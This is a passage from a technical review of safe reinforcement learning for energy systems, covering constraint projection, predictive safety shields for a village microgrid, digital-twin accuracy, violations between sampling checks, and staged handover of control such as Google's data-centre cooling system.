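The mismatch curves do not prove that both new methods met the hard constraint throughout training, although the team treats them as proof. The curves stay below 15%, but they show the total mismatch for a test week divided by that week's demand. A total of 10% could include 15-minute steps with a mismatch above 15%.

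Before training, a simulated step took an average of 0.04 seconds with SafeFallback, 0.23 with OptLayer and 2.3 with GiveSafe, whose slowest step took 52 seconds. After training, all three averaged 0.06 to 0.07 seconds because the policies proposed far fewer forbidden actions. These delays don't matter if a plant's controller acts every 15 minutes, but GiveSafe would be too slow at finding a permitted command for a controller that acts every second.

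### Constraints that improve with data

All these methods depend on knowing how much heat a command will produce. A heat pump's output varies with the temperatures on both sides of it, and equipment loses efficiency with age. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses constraints that improve over time, in a second simulation of the same plant.

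They first combined projection with the fallback rule. If the closest permitted command is within a set distance of the proposal, the software uses it, and otherwise it follows the fallback rule. They call this *OptLayerPolicy*. A second version, *GreyOptLayerPolicy*, adds a learned correction to the engineers' constraint:

$$\bar{c}(s,a) + \hat{c}(s,a) \le 0$$

The first term is the engineers' formula, and the second is an estimate of its error, learned from plant data. If the formula predicts 600 kW of heat from the heat pump at 60% power but measurements average 570 kW, the learned correction is −30 kW. To get 600 kW, the solver then has to set the power to about 63%.

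The team deliberately started with rough formulas. Small neural networks learned corrections for the heat pump and the hot-water store. The program retrained them weekly in the first month and monthly after that. The average error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% of the output range for the heat pump, and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the store. The limits on each device's power did not change.

| Method | Utility before training | Utility after training | Heat mismatch after |
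|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35.7% | 100% | 22.3% |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 9.9% |
| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 6.1% |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% |

The team also ran the fallback rule on its own, which the 2022 study had not reported. The rule reached 97.2% utility without learning, with a heat mismatch of 6.3%. SafeFallback with an untrained policy reached 95.3%, so the random commands that passed its check made the plant perform slightly worse than the rule alone. SafeFallback's high starting utility therefore came from the engineers' rule. After ten simulated years of training, the best controller's combined cost was about 7% lower than the rule's. This comparison probably matters most to a plant owner.

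More accurate constraints improved the final utility from 103.2% to 104.9%, but the mismatch did not fall. Ceusters and colleagues explain that the policy pushes the plant to the constraints' limits and exploits any remaining modelling error. They also suggest that the rough formulas wrongly rejected more commands, and that the resulting penalties made the policy more cautious. If so, the rough formulas had provided an accidental safety margin, and improving them traded this margin for lower costs. An operator who wants a margin should add one explicitly.

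About 5 percentage points of the mismatch come from the simulation, which omits the fast controllers that hold each device at its setpoint, so the projection methods were already close to their lowest possible mismatch. The learned corrections also increased the software's running time from about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per step.

### When learning revises a hard constraint

In the 2023 study, the requirement that heat production match demand is fixed, and retraining changes only the estimate of how much heat each command produces. Between updates, the policy cannot change the requirement or the estimate, and the software checks every command. The requirement still fits the definition of a hard constraint, assuming the current estimate is accurate enough.

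That assumption needs checking again after every update, because a test of the old constraint is weak evidence about the new one. The policy also influences the constraint indirectly, since it chooses the commands that produce the data. If it never runs the heat pump at full power, there is no data from which to learn the correction at that level.

A faulty meter would be worse. If the heat meter reads 5% too high, the learned correction will overestimate the plant's heat output by 5%. The building then gets too little heat, even though the records show a perfect balance. The team leaves faulty and noisy measurements to future work.

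For a one-sided limit, such as a maximum temperature, a plant owner could immediately accept updates that narrow the permitted range and require approval for updates that widen it. This would not work for a heat balance, because an update moves the permitted commands instead of narrowing or widening their range. Each heat balance update would need testing on separate measurements before it takes effect.

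### Putting the correction inside the network

Projection can also be the last layer of the policy's neural network, so that training takes the correction into account. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) call their version PROF in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*.

Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each output would affect the result, and *differentiable projection* includes the correction in this calculation. For the two batteries, raising the proposal for the first battery from 80 to 81 kW changes the corrected commands from 60 and 40 kW to 60.5 and 39.5 kW. Training therefore accounts for the power that a higher proposal for the first battery takes from the second.

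Raising both proposals by 1 kW doesn't change the corrected command, because the projection removes the increase. Since small changes to the total have no effect, training has no signal that would bring the proposals back within the limit. This is a problem if the best command is well within the limit, say 40 and 30 kW. Chen, Donti and colleagues supply the missing signal by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and corrected commands.

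The method requires a *convex* permitted set, in which any mixture of two permitted commands is also permitted. A CHP unit that must be off or above half power does not meet this condition, because off and full power are permitted but a quarter of full power, which lies between them, is forbidden. Rules for such devices need an approximation or a different method.

The first test used a simulated 600 m² space in Pittsburgh with water-based heating. The controller set the water temperature, and a linear model of the building translated the comfort range into limits on the commands for the next three hours. Projecting its commands onto these limits made the controller preheat the rooms before people arrived, which the controller it had first learned to copy never did. On some cold mornings the rooms were still too cool, because even three hours of full heating was not enough.

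PROF used 4% less heating than the best earlier learning controller in the comparison, and 8% less than a version that had the same projection but passed no learning signal through it. The five runs of each version varied by roughly 6%, so the 8% difference is encouraging but not conclusive.

In the second test, PROF controlled 21 solar installations on a simulated feeder for a week, making a decision every second. The team used a linear approximation of the grid with a known maximum error, and tightened the voltage limits to allow for that error. PROF had no voltage violations in 604,800 steps, even though its neural network started with random weights. Under a conventional strategy, in which each inverter responds only to its local voltage, voltages exceeded the limits 22% of the time.

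*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of layer, with limits chosen so that the system can always stay safe after any permitted action. This addresses one weakness of the heating controller, which could reach a cold morning when no permitted command would warm the rooms in time.

### Choosing the best permitted command

Software can search for the permitted command with the highest Q-value instead of correcting a proposed one. This is easy for a battery with three actions but much harder for continuous commands when a neural network estimates the Q-values. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Hou, Vergara and colleagues, 2023) handles continuous commands by turning the trained network into a mathematical program.

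Each unit in their network calculates a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An on/off variable can record which case applies, and the rest of the network is then a set of linear equations. A solver can search these equations for the command with the highest Q-value within the operating limits. For the two batteries, this method would give 80 and 20 kW if the network were accurate, whereas projection gives 60 and 40 kW.

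Hou and colleagues simulated three generators, a battery, solar panels and a 30 kW grid connection. During training, only a penalty discouraged imbalances between supply and demand, and the average imbalance was still about 12 kW at the end. They then added the solver for the tests, where it enforced the power balance and the limits on how fast each generator could change its output. The imbalance was zero over 30 test days. Operating costs were 13.7% above those of an ideal schedule calculated with perfect knowledge of future demand and solar output.

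Three standard learning controllers had costs 31.5% to 52.4% above the ideal and did not balance supply and demand. None of them had a hard constraint, so this comparison does not show whether the solver is better than projection. With the solver, the tests took 17 seconds instead of 4 to 5.

The solver can choose a poor action if the Q-values are inaccurate. In one example, it ran the most expensive generator at the peak hour, although the ideal schedule did not use that generator then. The action satisfied the power balance, but the network's estimate of its value was wrong.

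### Whether hard constraints reduce performance

Zhang and colleagues avoided hard limits partly because of their effect on exploration. In the first multi-energy study, however, unconstrained learning needed about a year of simulated operation to match OptLayer's starting performance and almost two and a half years to match SafeFallback's.

Random commands in this plant produce far too much heat, so most of the commands the rules forbid are also useless. Trying them would teach the policy little that the engineers do not already know. Such rules speed up learning by narrowing the search.

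In the first study, OptLayer started well below SafeFallback but overtook it after about ten simulated months. In the second, all the projection methods overtook SafeFallback within about two months. Projection probably does better over time because it keeps much of the policy's proposed action, so the policy gets more feedback on its own choices than it does when the fallback rule replaces the action completely.

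Hou and colleagues found a case where correcting commands seemed to hurt performance. They compared their method with one that projects commands using a learned linear model. The projection method had lower costs and smaller imbalances early in training, but then stopped reducing the imbalance. Hou and colleagues attribute this both to the linear model being too simple for the system and to the changes made to the policy's commands during exploration. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but an inaccurate constraint can block good commands and let bad ones through.

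Even a correct constraint can exclude the best command if it includes a safety margin. After a day of training, PROF's solar controller performed almost as well as its tightened limits allowed, but it still wasted more solar power than a controller with an exact grid model would have, and more training could not recover this loss. However, the margin was needed to make the controller fast enough to use. The exact calculation took 1.02 seconds on a laptop, slightly longer than the one-second control step, while PROF took about 0.013 seconds.

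The cooling rule of Huo and colleagues permits only cooling levels that, if held indefinitely, would bring the room to a temperature within its comfort range. Suppose that range is 22 to 25 °C and the corresponding cooling levels are 3 to 5 kW. The rule then forbids an hour of cooling at 8 kW when electricity is cheap, even if the room would only fall from 25 to 23 °C. It also permits 3 kW in a room that starts at 28 °C, although the room might stay too warm for hours. To get both cases right, the rule would have to use the predicted temperature at the end of the next hour.

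## Checking rules against what happens next

Most of the rules so far apply to the state of the plant when a command is given or one step later. A command can satisfy all of them and still make a later violation unavoidable, because some equipment takes much longer than one step to respond.

In a village powered by a wind turbine, a battery and a fuel generator, the policy might stop the generator to save fuel. The battery is above its minimum charge and covers the gap, so the command breaks no rule. But the generator now needs five minutes to cool down and another three to warm up before it can deliver full power. If the battery runs out after four minutes, the village loses power, and no command after the stop could have prevented it.

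To catch this, a shield has to check before allowing the stop that the microgrid could still recover afterwards.

### Simulating a way out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes how to make this check for robots. Besides the policy, the method needs a fallback controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a walking robot, these are the states in which it stands upright and still. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller can bring the system from there to one of these safe states within a fixed number of steps, without breaking a limit on the way.

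At every step, the shield does three things:

1. It simulates the policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback controller.
3. If the simulation reaches the safe set without a violation, it carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the fallback controller's action.

If an action passes this test, the simulation has shown that the fallback works from the next state. If the policy's next proposal fails, the shield switches to the fallback and follows a path it has already checked. The system therefore stays safe however bad the policy is, provided it starts in the safe set and the simulation is correct. If a simulation takes too long, the shield can count it as a failure and use the fallback.

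The fallback doesn't have to work from every state, because the shield keeps the system in states from which it does. Bastani even allows a learned controller to handle recovery, since the shield simulates that controller before relying on it.

A poor fallback makes the shield overcautious, though. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that the shield tests whether the fallback would be safe, so it may block an action even when continuing with the policy would have been safe. They compare Bastani's shield with *gatekeeper*, which simulates the policy for longer and looks for the latest moment when switching to the fallback would still work. They prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where Bastani's shield does, and it may do so in others. But simulating a microgrid policy for longer requires predicting the demand and wind it will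 respond to.

A shield can also search for a new recovery plan at every step instead of simulating a fixed one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes *predictive safety filters* that work this way. The filter passes a proposed command unchanged if a safe plan exists after it, and otherwise alters the command as little as possible. This can permit commands that a fixed plan would rule out, but it requires solving an optimization problem each time.

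### Rules for a village microgrid

Nekoei and colleagues, some of them at Hydro-Québec's research institute, applied Bastani's approach to a simulated village with a wind turbine, a 672 kWh battery and two 400 kW generators. The demand and wind data come from a year of measurements at real remote microgrids. Demand ranged from 180 to 540 kW, and available wind power from 0 to 400 kW.

The team grouped the rules by the equipment they apply to:

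| Equipment | Rules |
|---|---|
| Battery | Keep the charge between 10% and 90%, or above 5% in an emergency |
| Each generator | Warm up for 3 minutes at 100 kW and cool down for 5 minutes at zero; run for at least 30 minutes; otherwise produce 120 to 400 kW, or up to 440 kW in an emergency; average no more than 70% of capacity over the last 48 hours of operation |
| Both generators | Run the second only if the first is on; run both at the same percentage of capacity |
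| Whole microgrid | Match generation to demand at every step; use wind before fuel |

The rules come from industrial norms and the engineers' knowledge of the equipment. The 70% average, for example, is from ISO 8528-1, a standard for generators. The fixed starting order lets a village's existing control system take over if necessary. No operator supervises or overrides the controller in the study.

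Every minute, the policy decides whether to start a generator, stop one or leave them as they are, and how much power the battery should supply or take. The rules determine everything else. The software follows the policy's battery command if it can, then uses wind, and has the generators supply the rest. If supply and demand still don't match, it changes the battery command.

Each group of equipment has its own digital twin, and the twin of the whole microgrid contains the others. This prevents a rule at one level from assuming power that a rule at another level prohibits. For example, if the village needs 300 kW from a generator that is still warming up, the twin predicts only 100 kW, which leaves 200 kW for the battery to supply. The number of twins could grow very quickly with more levels, but with the three levels here, each decision took less than 0.05 seconds.

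Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, used a single safety layer for a similar problem, in which a microgrid has to be ready to lose its connection to the main grid. They worked backwards from that event to calculate a limit that changes over time, and projected unsafe commands onto the permitted set. Nekoei and colleagues accept that this works without much loss of performance, but argue that one layer is hard to design when it has to enforce every rule at once.

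### The nine-minute look-ahead

A generator that has just stopped can be unavailable for up to eight minutes, counting cool-down and warm-up. The shield therefore simulates nine minutes for each proposed generator command. In the first minute it applies the policy's command, and in the remaining eight it applies a fallback plan that orders a generator to start.

The result depends on demand, wind and the policy's later battery commands, and the shield has no data on any of these in advance. It simulates two scenarios rather than using the demand and wind forecasts that the policy receives, so that its guarantee does not depend on their accuracy.

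In the worst-case scenario, demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its historical minimum, each at the fastest rate on record, while the policy sets the battery to discharge as fast as possible. The battery and generators may use their emergency reserves. In the constant scenario, demand and wind stay as they are, and the battery and generators may not use their reserves. The first scenario guards against a power cut, and the second makes the controller less likely to need the reserves on an ordinary day.

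If either simulation predicts a shortage, the shield replaces the command with the nearest one that passes. It replaces "stop" with "do nothing", and if that fails too, with "start".

Simulating nine minutes is enough only if the village is safe once the generators are running. Nekoei and colleagues do not explicitly say that it is, but their figures support this. Together, the generators can supply 800 kW at normal capacity, or 560 kW at the highest average the standard permits. The highest recorded demand is 540 kW, so the generators could supply the village indefinitely without wind or a battery.

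As with projection, the nearest permitted command is not always the best one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, have the shield simulate several steps and use the results to update a local copy of the Q-values, so it can choose a replacement that also serves the policy's goal. Simulating more steps lets the shield account for later effects but takes more computation. They tested this only on small grid puzzles. The microgrid has just three generator commands, so there is less to gain from choosing the replacement this way.

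### Whether the battery can last eight minutes

Suppose one generator is running and the battery is at 15%. The policy proposes to stop the generator. The battery has 5% of its 672 kWh above the normal floor, and loses 5% of the energy it discharges, so it can deliver

$$0.05 \times 672 \times 0.95 \approx 32 \text{ kWh}$$

Over eight minutes, that is about 239 kW.

If demand is 300 kW and the wind supplies 200 kW, the shortfall is 100 kW. Covering it for eight minutes takes 13.3 kWh, and the battery ends at about 12.9%. By this calculation, stopping the generator is safe.

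If demand is 540 kW and the wind supplies 40 kW, the battery must cover a shortfall of 500 kW. At the moment of the stop, the battery would be within its charge limits and able to supply this, since its maximum output is 600 kW. But it would reach its 10% floor after 3 minutes and 50 seconds, and its emergency floor of 5% after 7 minutes and 40 seconds.

The shield's simulation also counts the 100 kW that the generator produces during its three-minute warm-up, which reduces the energy needed in the second case from 66.7 to 61.7 kWh. The battery can deliver 63.8 kWh if it uses its reserve, which is just enough. But the reserve can't be used in the constant scenario, so the shield would still block the stop. The stop would probably fail the worst-case scenario too, because the battery would run out if the wind supplied just 17 kW less throughout.

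The 100 kW case is also less certain than it looks. In the worst case, the policy drains the battery faster than necessary, demand rises and the wind drops. Whether the stop passes depends on how quickly demand and wind have changed in the past.

### Less fuel and no shortages

Nekoei and colleagues trained the policy for 100,000 simulated minutes, or about 69 days, and repeated the training with 10 random seeds. They tested each policy on the first 10 days of every month from February to November, 100 days in all, and none of the shielded controllers broke a rule.

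The learned policy burned 24% less fuel than a conventional program copied from one already used in industry, with similar battery wear. The conventional program always keeps one generator on. A running generator has to produce at least 120 kW outside its warm-up and cool-down, so it burns at least 40 litres an hour even when the wind could supply the whole village. The learned policy can turn both generators off because the shield checks that one can restart in time. Running with both off probably accounts for part of the saving.

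The shield alone did not make the controller efficient. A policy that chose commands at random performed badly with the same shield. A simple program that always tried to stop the generators and discharge the battery used little fuel but wore the battery out quickly. The learned policy balanced fuel use and battery wear better, although the team measured wear in arbitrary units and says the wear model needs calibrating against a real battery.

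The team then removed the look-ahead test but apparently kept the simpler rules. The conventional program still worked well because it never turns off its last generator. A program designed to save fuel burned very little but often left the village short of power. A learned policy with a fixed penalty for shortages used more fuel than the shielded policy and still caused some shortages.

Lagrangian training, which adjusts the penalty automatically, did better. With one multiplier for power imbalance and another for overloaded generators, the policy learned to avoid shortages over 100 varied test days without a look-ahead test to block bad commands. It also learned to be more cautious than the shielded policy, so it used more fuel. Lower fuel use was the shield's clearest measured advantage here.

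### Why penalizing interventions backfired

Nekoei and colleagues also tested whether to penalize the policy for corrections, as Huo and colleagues and Ceusters and colleagues did. They trained one policy with the shield and no penalty, one with the shield and a penalty for every correction, and one without the shield but with a penalty for shortages. The policy trained without a penalty performed best. The other two kept the generators on longer to reduce their chance of a penalty.

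This may be because the worst case rarely happens. The shield blocks the policy from stopping the generator if the battery could run out under the fastest changes on record, even though the battery would have lasted in most of these cases. Penalizing the policy for proposing these stops teaches it to avoid many others that the shield would have allowed. If the shield blocks a stop without a penalty, the only downside is the fuel burned while the generator stays on.

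Like a policy trained with a mask, the policy trained without a penalty should not run without its shield. This restriction is probably acceptable in return for the fuel saved if the plant owner intends to keep the shield on permanently.

### When the digital twin is wrong

The record of no violations is weak evidence of safety on a real microgrid, because the twin was exact. At every step, it received the battery's true charge and each generator's true state. Nekoei and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes accurate twins. They consider exact readings realistic with available sensors, and suggest adding safety margins where a twin is imperfect.

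A small measurement error can matter a great deal near a limit. If the battery in the example reads 15% but is really at 13%, it can supply only 144 kW instead of 239 kW for eight minutes before it reaches its floor. A stop that leaves a 200 kW shortfall would look safe, but the battery would reach its floor in less than six minutes. The fallback plan also assumes that a generator starts on command, and neither scenario covers one that fails to start.

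The shield's worst case also depends on past extremes. The training and test days seem to come from the same year of data, and the team does not report keeping the test days out of training. If the fastest changes on record also come from that year, demand could never have risen faster in the tests than the shield assumed. In that case, the tests show that the software applies its rules correctly, but not how it would perform in a winter colder than any on record.

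In one simulated test in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a fault changed how the reactor's steam generator behaved. The digital twin updated its model of the plant and changed the power limit, but the team had calculated the set of permitted commands beforehand and did not update it. The paper attributes the constraint violations that followed to inaccuracies in both the model and that set.

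A shield can also account for uncertainty in its predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that uses a learned model to predict a range of likely outcomes. The shield accepts an action only if the fallback would recover the system with high probability. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it depends on the model estimating its own uncertainty well.

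Digital twins have been useful in real facilities for a less demanding task. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, used one to test policies before applying them to the cooling system of a working data centre, with an expert verifying the results. They report energy savings of up to 4.09% without violating the centre's service agreements. The team keeps updating the twin with live sensor data so that it reflects gradual changes in the equipment.

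### Looking only one step ahead

The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* simulates a single step. In the version the appendix describes, the policy can disconnect one line or do nothing. If the simulation predicts that any line would carry more than 98% of its capacity, the shield blocks the action and does nothing instead.

The paper's main text describes the policy as unaware of safety limits, but the paper also says that the training reward penalized overloaded lines and grid collapse, so the policy could have learned to avoid some unsafe actions before the shield was added.

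A bigger problem is that this shield falls back on doing nothing without checking that this is safe. After a line fails, doing nothing may overload the next one. The shield in the village microgrid, by contrast, checks that starting a generator will work before relying on it.

The study tested controllers on a small grid with a forced line outage, and then on a larger grid not used in training. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. A line loading of 1 means the line is at full capacity.

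| Test and controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, outage: plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, outage: plain policy and shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, outage: two-level policy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid: plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid: shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
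| Larger grid: two-level policy | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid: two-level policy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shield tripled how long the plain policy survived but did not enforce its own limit, since lines still reached an average peak of 114% of capacity. The two-level policy stayed well within the limit and needed a veto in only one run in four on average, so its good result came mostly from the policy rather than the shield.

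On the larger grid, which the study presents as evidence that the controller works on unseen grids without retraining, every controller lasted all 200 steps. This included the plain policy with no shield, whose peak loading was only one percentage point higher than the full system's. In a separate test on another unseen grid, the full system lasted 190 steps on average with a peak loading of 0.84, but the study gives no results for other controllers on that grid.

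The study also concludes that a shield on its own is too cautious. The appendix defines "shield only" as choosing actions at random and vetoing those that fail the test. In normal conditions on the small grid, this lasted only 102 steps, against 164 for the plain policy and 188 for the plain policy with the shield. The early failure looks like a weakness of the one-step test rather than excess caution. A controller that disconnects lines at random can pass the test each time and still gradually weaken the grid until it fails. The microgrid study's random policy also did badly behind a shield, although it never broke a rule, because rejecting bad actions doesn't produce a good plan.

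These results need more caution than most. The paper has a single author and still contains a drafting note about replacing missing figures. It describes the larger grid as having 118 buses and 59 transmission lines, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 links. The paper also leaves unclear what the two-level policy does without the shield, because the appendix describes the shield as the policy's lower level.

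The study recommends looking several steps ahead, because overloads can spread with a delay. It notes that a shield for a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) trains a neural network on simulator runs to predict the highest line loading one step after an action. In that paper, the network guides the policy's choices. If a shield relied on it to check actions, a prediction error could let through an action that overloads a line.

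### Violations between checks

Controllers check the plant at intervals, but the plant changes continuously. It can therefore violate a limit and return within it between two checks without any record, or stay in violation longer than the checks show.

*Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rule that no power line may be overloaded for more than 10 minutes, applied to a controller that checks the grid every 5 minutes. An obvious way to program the rule, requiring the overload to be gone within 10 minutes of its first detection, can miss violations. Suppose a line becomes overloaded at 12:01 and clears at 12:14. The controller detects the overload at 12:05 and finds the line clear at 12:15, so the program counts 10 minutes, although the overload lasted 13.

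The remedy is a stricter rule for the checks. If the permitted time is $\kappa$ and the interval between checks is $\Delta$, the overload must be gone within

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\kappa}{\Delta} \right\rfloor - 1\right)\Delta$$

of its first detection, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 10 and 5 minutes, this gives 5 minutes, so the line must be clear at the very next check. The overload cannot have begun before the last clear check, at 12:00, and must be over by 12:10, so it lasts less than 10 minutes. The program would report the overload in the example at 12:10, when the controller finds the line still overloaded.

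The stricter rule also rejects some harmless cases. For example, an overload from 12:04 to 12:11 lasts only 7 minutes, but the controller detects it at both 12:05 and 12:10. Checking every minute would reduce such false alarms, because the rule would then allow 9 minutes after the first detection.

Cheng and colleagues argue that blackouts don't require a stricter rule as long as restoring power always takes longer than the interval between checks. At least one check will then fall within every blackout.

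A learned controller tested on a simulated grid satisfied the stricter overload rule with an estimated probability of 0.8912. Its chance of satisfying the original 10-minute rule is at least as high, but the remaining chance of failure, up to 11%, is far too high for a real grid. The controller had no shield, though the team says engineers could build one from the stricter rule.

The formal version of the 10-minute rule only requires the line to drop below its limit at some moment within 10 minutes. A line that is overloaded for 9 minutes, recovers for a few seconds and is overloaded for another 9 would satisfy the rule, although it might barely have cooled in between. If the purpose is to prevent overheating, the rule should limit the line's temperature or its total overload over a longer period.

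Engineers can add a margin to a limit that the plant must never cross. Suppose the water in a cooling system must stay below 45°F and can warm by at most 0.2 degrees a minute. If the controller checks it every 5 minutes, the water could warm by 1 degree between checks, so the controller should act at 44°F. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) derives such a margin and proves that it keeps the system within its limits even between checks. The margin is usually small when checks are frequent. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) enlarges the margin to cover errors in the model too.

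A controller can also predict the worst value in the interval instead of the value at its end. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller predicted each sensor's highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes. The village microgrid needs a similar safeguard within each minute, because its simulation advances in one-minute steps. A sudden rise in demand could cause a shortage of a few seconds that would not appear in the simulation, so a real microgrid would need faster equipment to balance supply and demand between the controller's decisions.

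## Supervising the controller once it is running

Rules and shields limit what a controller can do, but plant operators still have to decide when it may start giving commands and when it must stop. They can hand over control in stages, and software can hand it back automatically. Human supervision is probably the hardest part to design, because a person may have only minutes to notice a problem that occurs a few times a year.

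### Handing over control in stages

A cautious owner can start with the shadow mode that *LC-Opt* proposes, in which software logs the new controller's commands but does not use them. In the next stage, the controller recommends actions, and a person checks them and carries them out. The controller then runs the plant directly, first within narrow limits and later within wider ones. The criteria below are one reasonable set, and each plant would need its own numbers.

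| Stage | What should permit the next stage | What should reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| Logged proposals | Few proposals break a rule, and engineers can explain those that do | Predictions drift away from measurements |
| Recommendations | Accepted recommendations have the predicted effect, and operators reject few of them | Operators reject more, or stop checking |
| Direct control, narrow limits | No serious violations, a low and steady intervention rate, and successful practice handovers | A serious violation, lost communication or a rising intervention rate |
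| Direct control, wider limits | Each further widening passes the same tests | The same events, or a major change to the equipment or software |

Each stage leaves something untested. In shadow mode, the old controller keeps bringing the plant back to normal, so the new controller's small errors cannot build up. If the new controller always cools slightly too little, each logged command looks harmless, but a day of such commands would leave the building too warm.

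Recommendations affect the plant only after an operator has screened them. If operators reject the strangest ones, the plant's records provide little evidence of what the controller would do without that screening.

Direct control should therefore begin within limits so narrow that the worst permitted command does no harm, even if it stays in force until someone notices. For example, an owner might let the controller choose chiller setpoints only between 44 and 46°F. If it then gets stuck at 46°F over a weekend, the building wastes some energy or feels slightly warm.

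Wider limits expose the controller to conditions for which it has little data, so it makes sense to widen one limit at a time. Good performance in April is weak evidence of how the controller will perform in August.

Before the controller starts, owners should write down the criteria for scaling back its control, because once it is saving money, everyone involved has a reason to explain away a bad week. Some reversals also have to be automatic. If the controller loses contact with the plant, the fallback controller should take over within one or two decision intervals, without waiting for human approval.

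### How Google moved to direct control

Google went through most of these stages in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is the company's own account. In 2016, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and carried out. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they said that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without the manual work.

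A system that made a recommendation every five minutes, the interval Google later used for direct control, would make 288 a day. If operators took three minutes to check and carry out each one, they would spend more than 14 hours a day on the task.

Under direct control, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy use and temperature. Among the combinations that satisfy the safety constraints, the software chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.

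Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which apply before a command takes effect. The software estimates its confidence in each possible command and discards those with low confidence. It also checks the chosen command against constraints the operators defined, and the data centre's local control system then checks it against a separate set. The local check protects the plant from a fault in the cloud software, but it offers less protection if both sets of constraints came from the same faulty document.

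As further safeguards, the system continuously monitors the plant for violations, and the cloud software stays in constant communication with the plant.

The other four are for when something goes wrong. If the AI system violates a constraint, control switches automatically to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao do not define. The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes. The conventional rules remain available as a backup. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the software's.

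The gradual switch matters because a sudden one can cause problems. If the learned controller has been running with warm water and the backup rules call for cold water, a sudden switch might start several chillers at once.

### What Google's savings figures show

Gamble and Gao report that when direct control began, cooling was 12% more efficient than before AI control, and nine months later it was about 30% more efficient. They measured efficiency as the electricity used per unit of cooling, and they attribute the increase to the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

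This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the commercial building trials, which alternated daily between two controllers. Google compared its results with a historical baseline, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement.

The graph also plots a "trailing twelve-month" figure. If this is an average that includes months before direct control began, it would have risen even if the controller never improved. For example, with a constant saving of 30% under direct control and no saving before it, the average would be 7.5% after three months and 22.5% after nine.

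Two years earlier, Google (2016) had announced that machine learning cut cooling energy by up to 40%. That figure is a maximum and the later 30% is an average, so comparing them does not show whether direct control saved more than the recommendations had. The team also gave up some savings for safety by keeping the controller within a narrow operating range, which it planned to widen later. The best argument for direct control in this account is that it reduces the operators' workload.

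Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, was amazed that the system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. He added that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," though engineers in the commercial building trials improved their rules several times. Such surprises can make supervision difficult, because an operator who sees unusually cold water on a winter night must decide whether the controller has found a better method or made a mistake, and the two may look the same on a control-room screen.

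### Whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe networks that predict the results of possible commands and software that picks the best one. This description also fits predictive control, an older approach that plans with a model of the plant. Rawat won't count the system as reinforcement learning until a public first-hand source confirms it, although the same survey elsewhere refers to "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling".

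The boundary between the two kinds of controller is blurred. The commercial building controller of Luo and colleagues also predicted the results of many commands and chose among them, and Rawat counts it as reinforcement learning. The label matters if someone cites Google's savings as evidence for reinforcement learning, but it matters much less for supervision, because all eight safeguards would work with either kind of controller. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) does use the label, and reports lower energy and water use in various weather conditions.

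Google's system is probably still in use in some form, though its present status is uncertain. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, calls it reinforcement learning and says it runs across Google's global fleet. But the magazine also reports Google's "up to 40%" as a flat 40%, so its other details need confirmation. It is unclear whether Google ever widened the system's operating limits as planned.

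### Handing back control when the controller is unsure

Google's software discards individual commands when its confidence is low. Another approach is to take the learned controller out of service until conditions look familiar again. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tests this in simulated distribution networks, where a policy sets generators, batteries, capacitor banks and transformers every hour.

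The method separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the day-to-day variation in demand, sunshine and prices, which more training data will not reduce. The second arises when the controller meets conditions unlike anything in its training, such as a heatwave or a damaged solar farm, and only this kind should trigger a handover.

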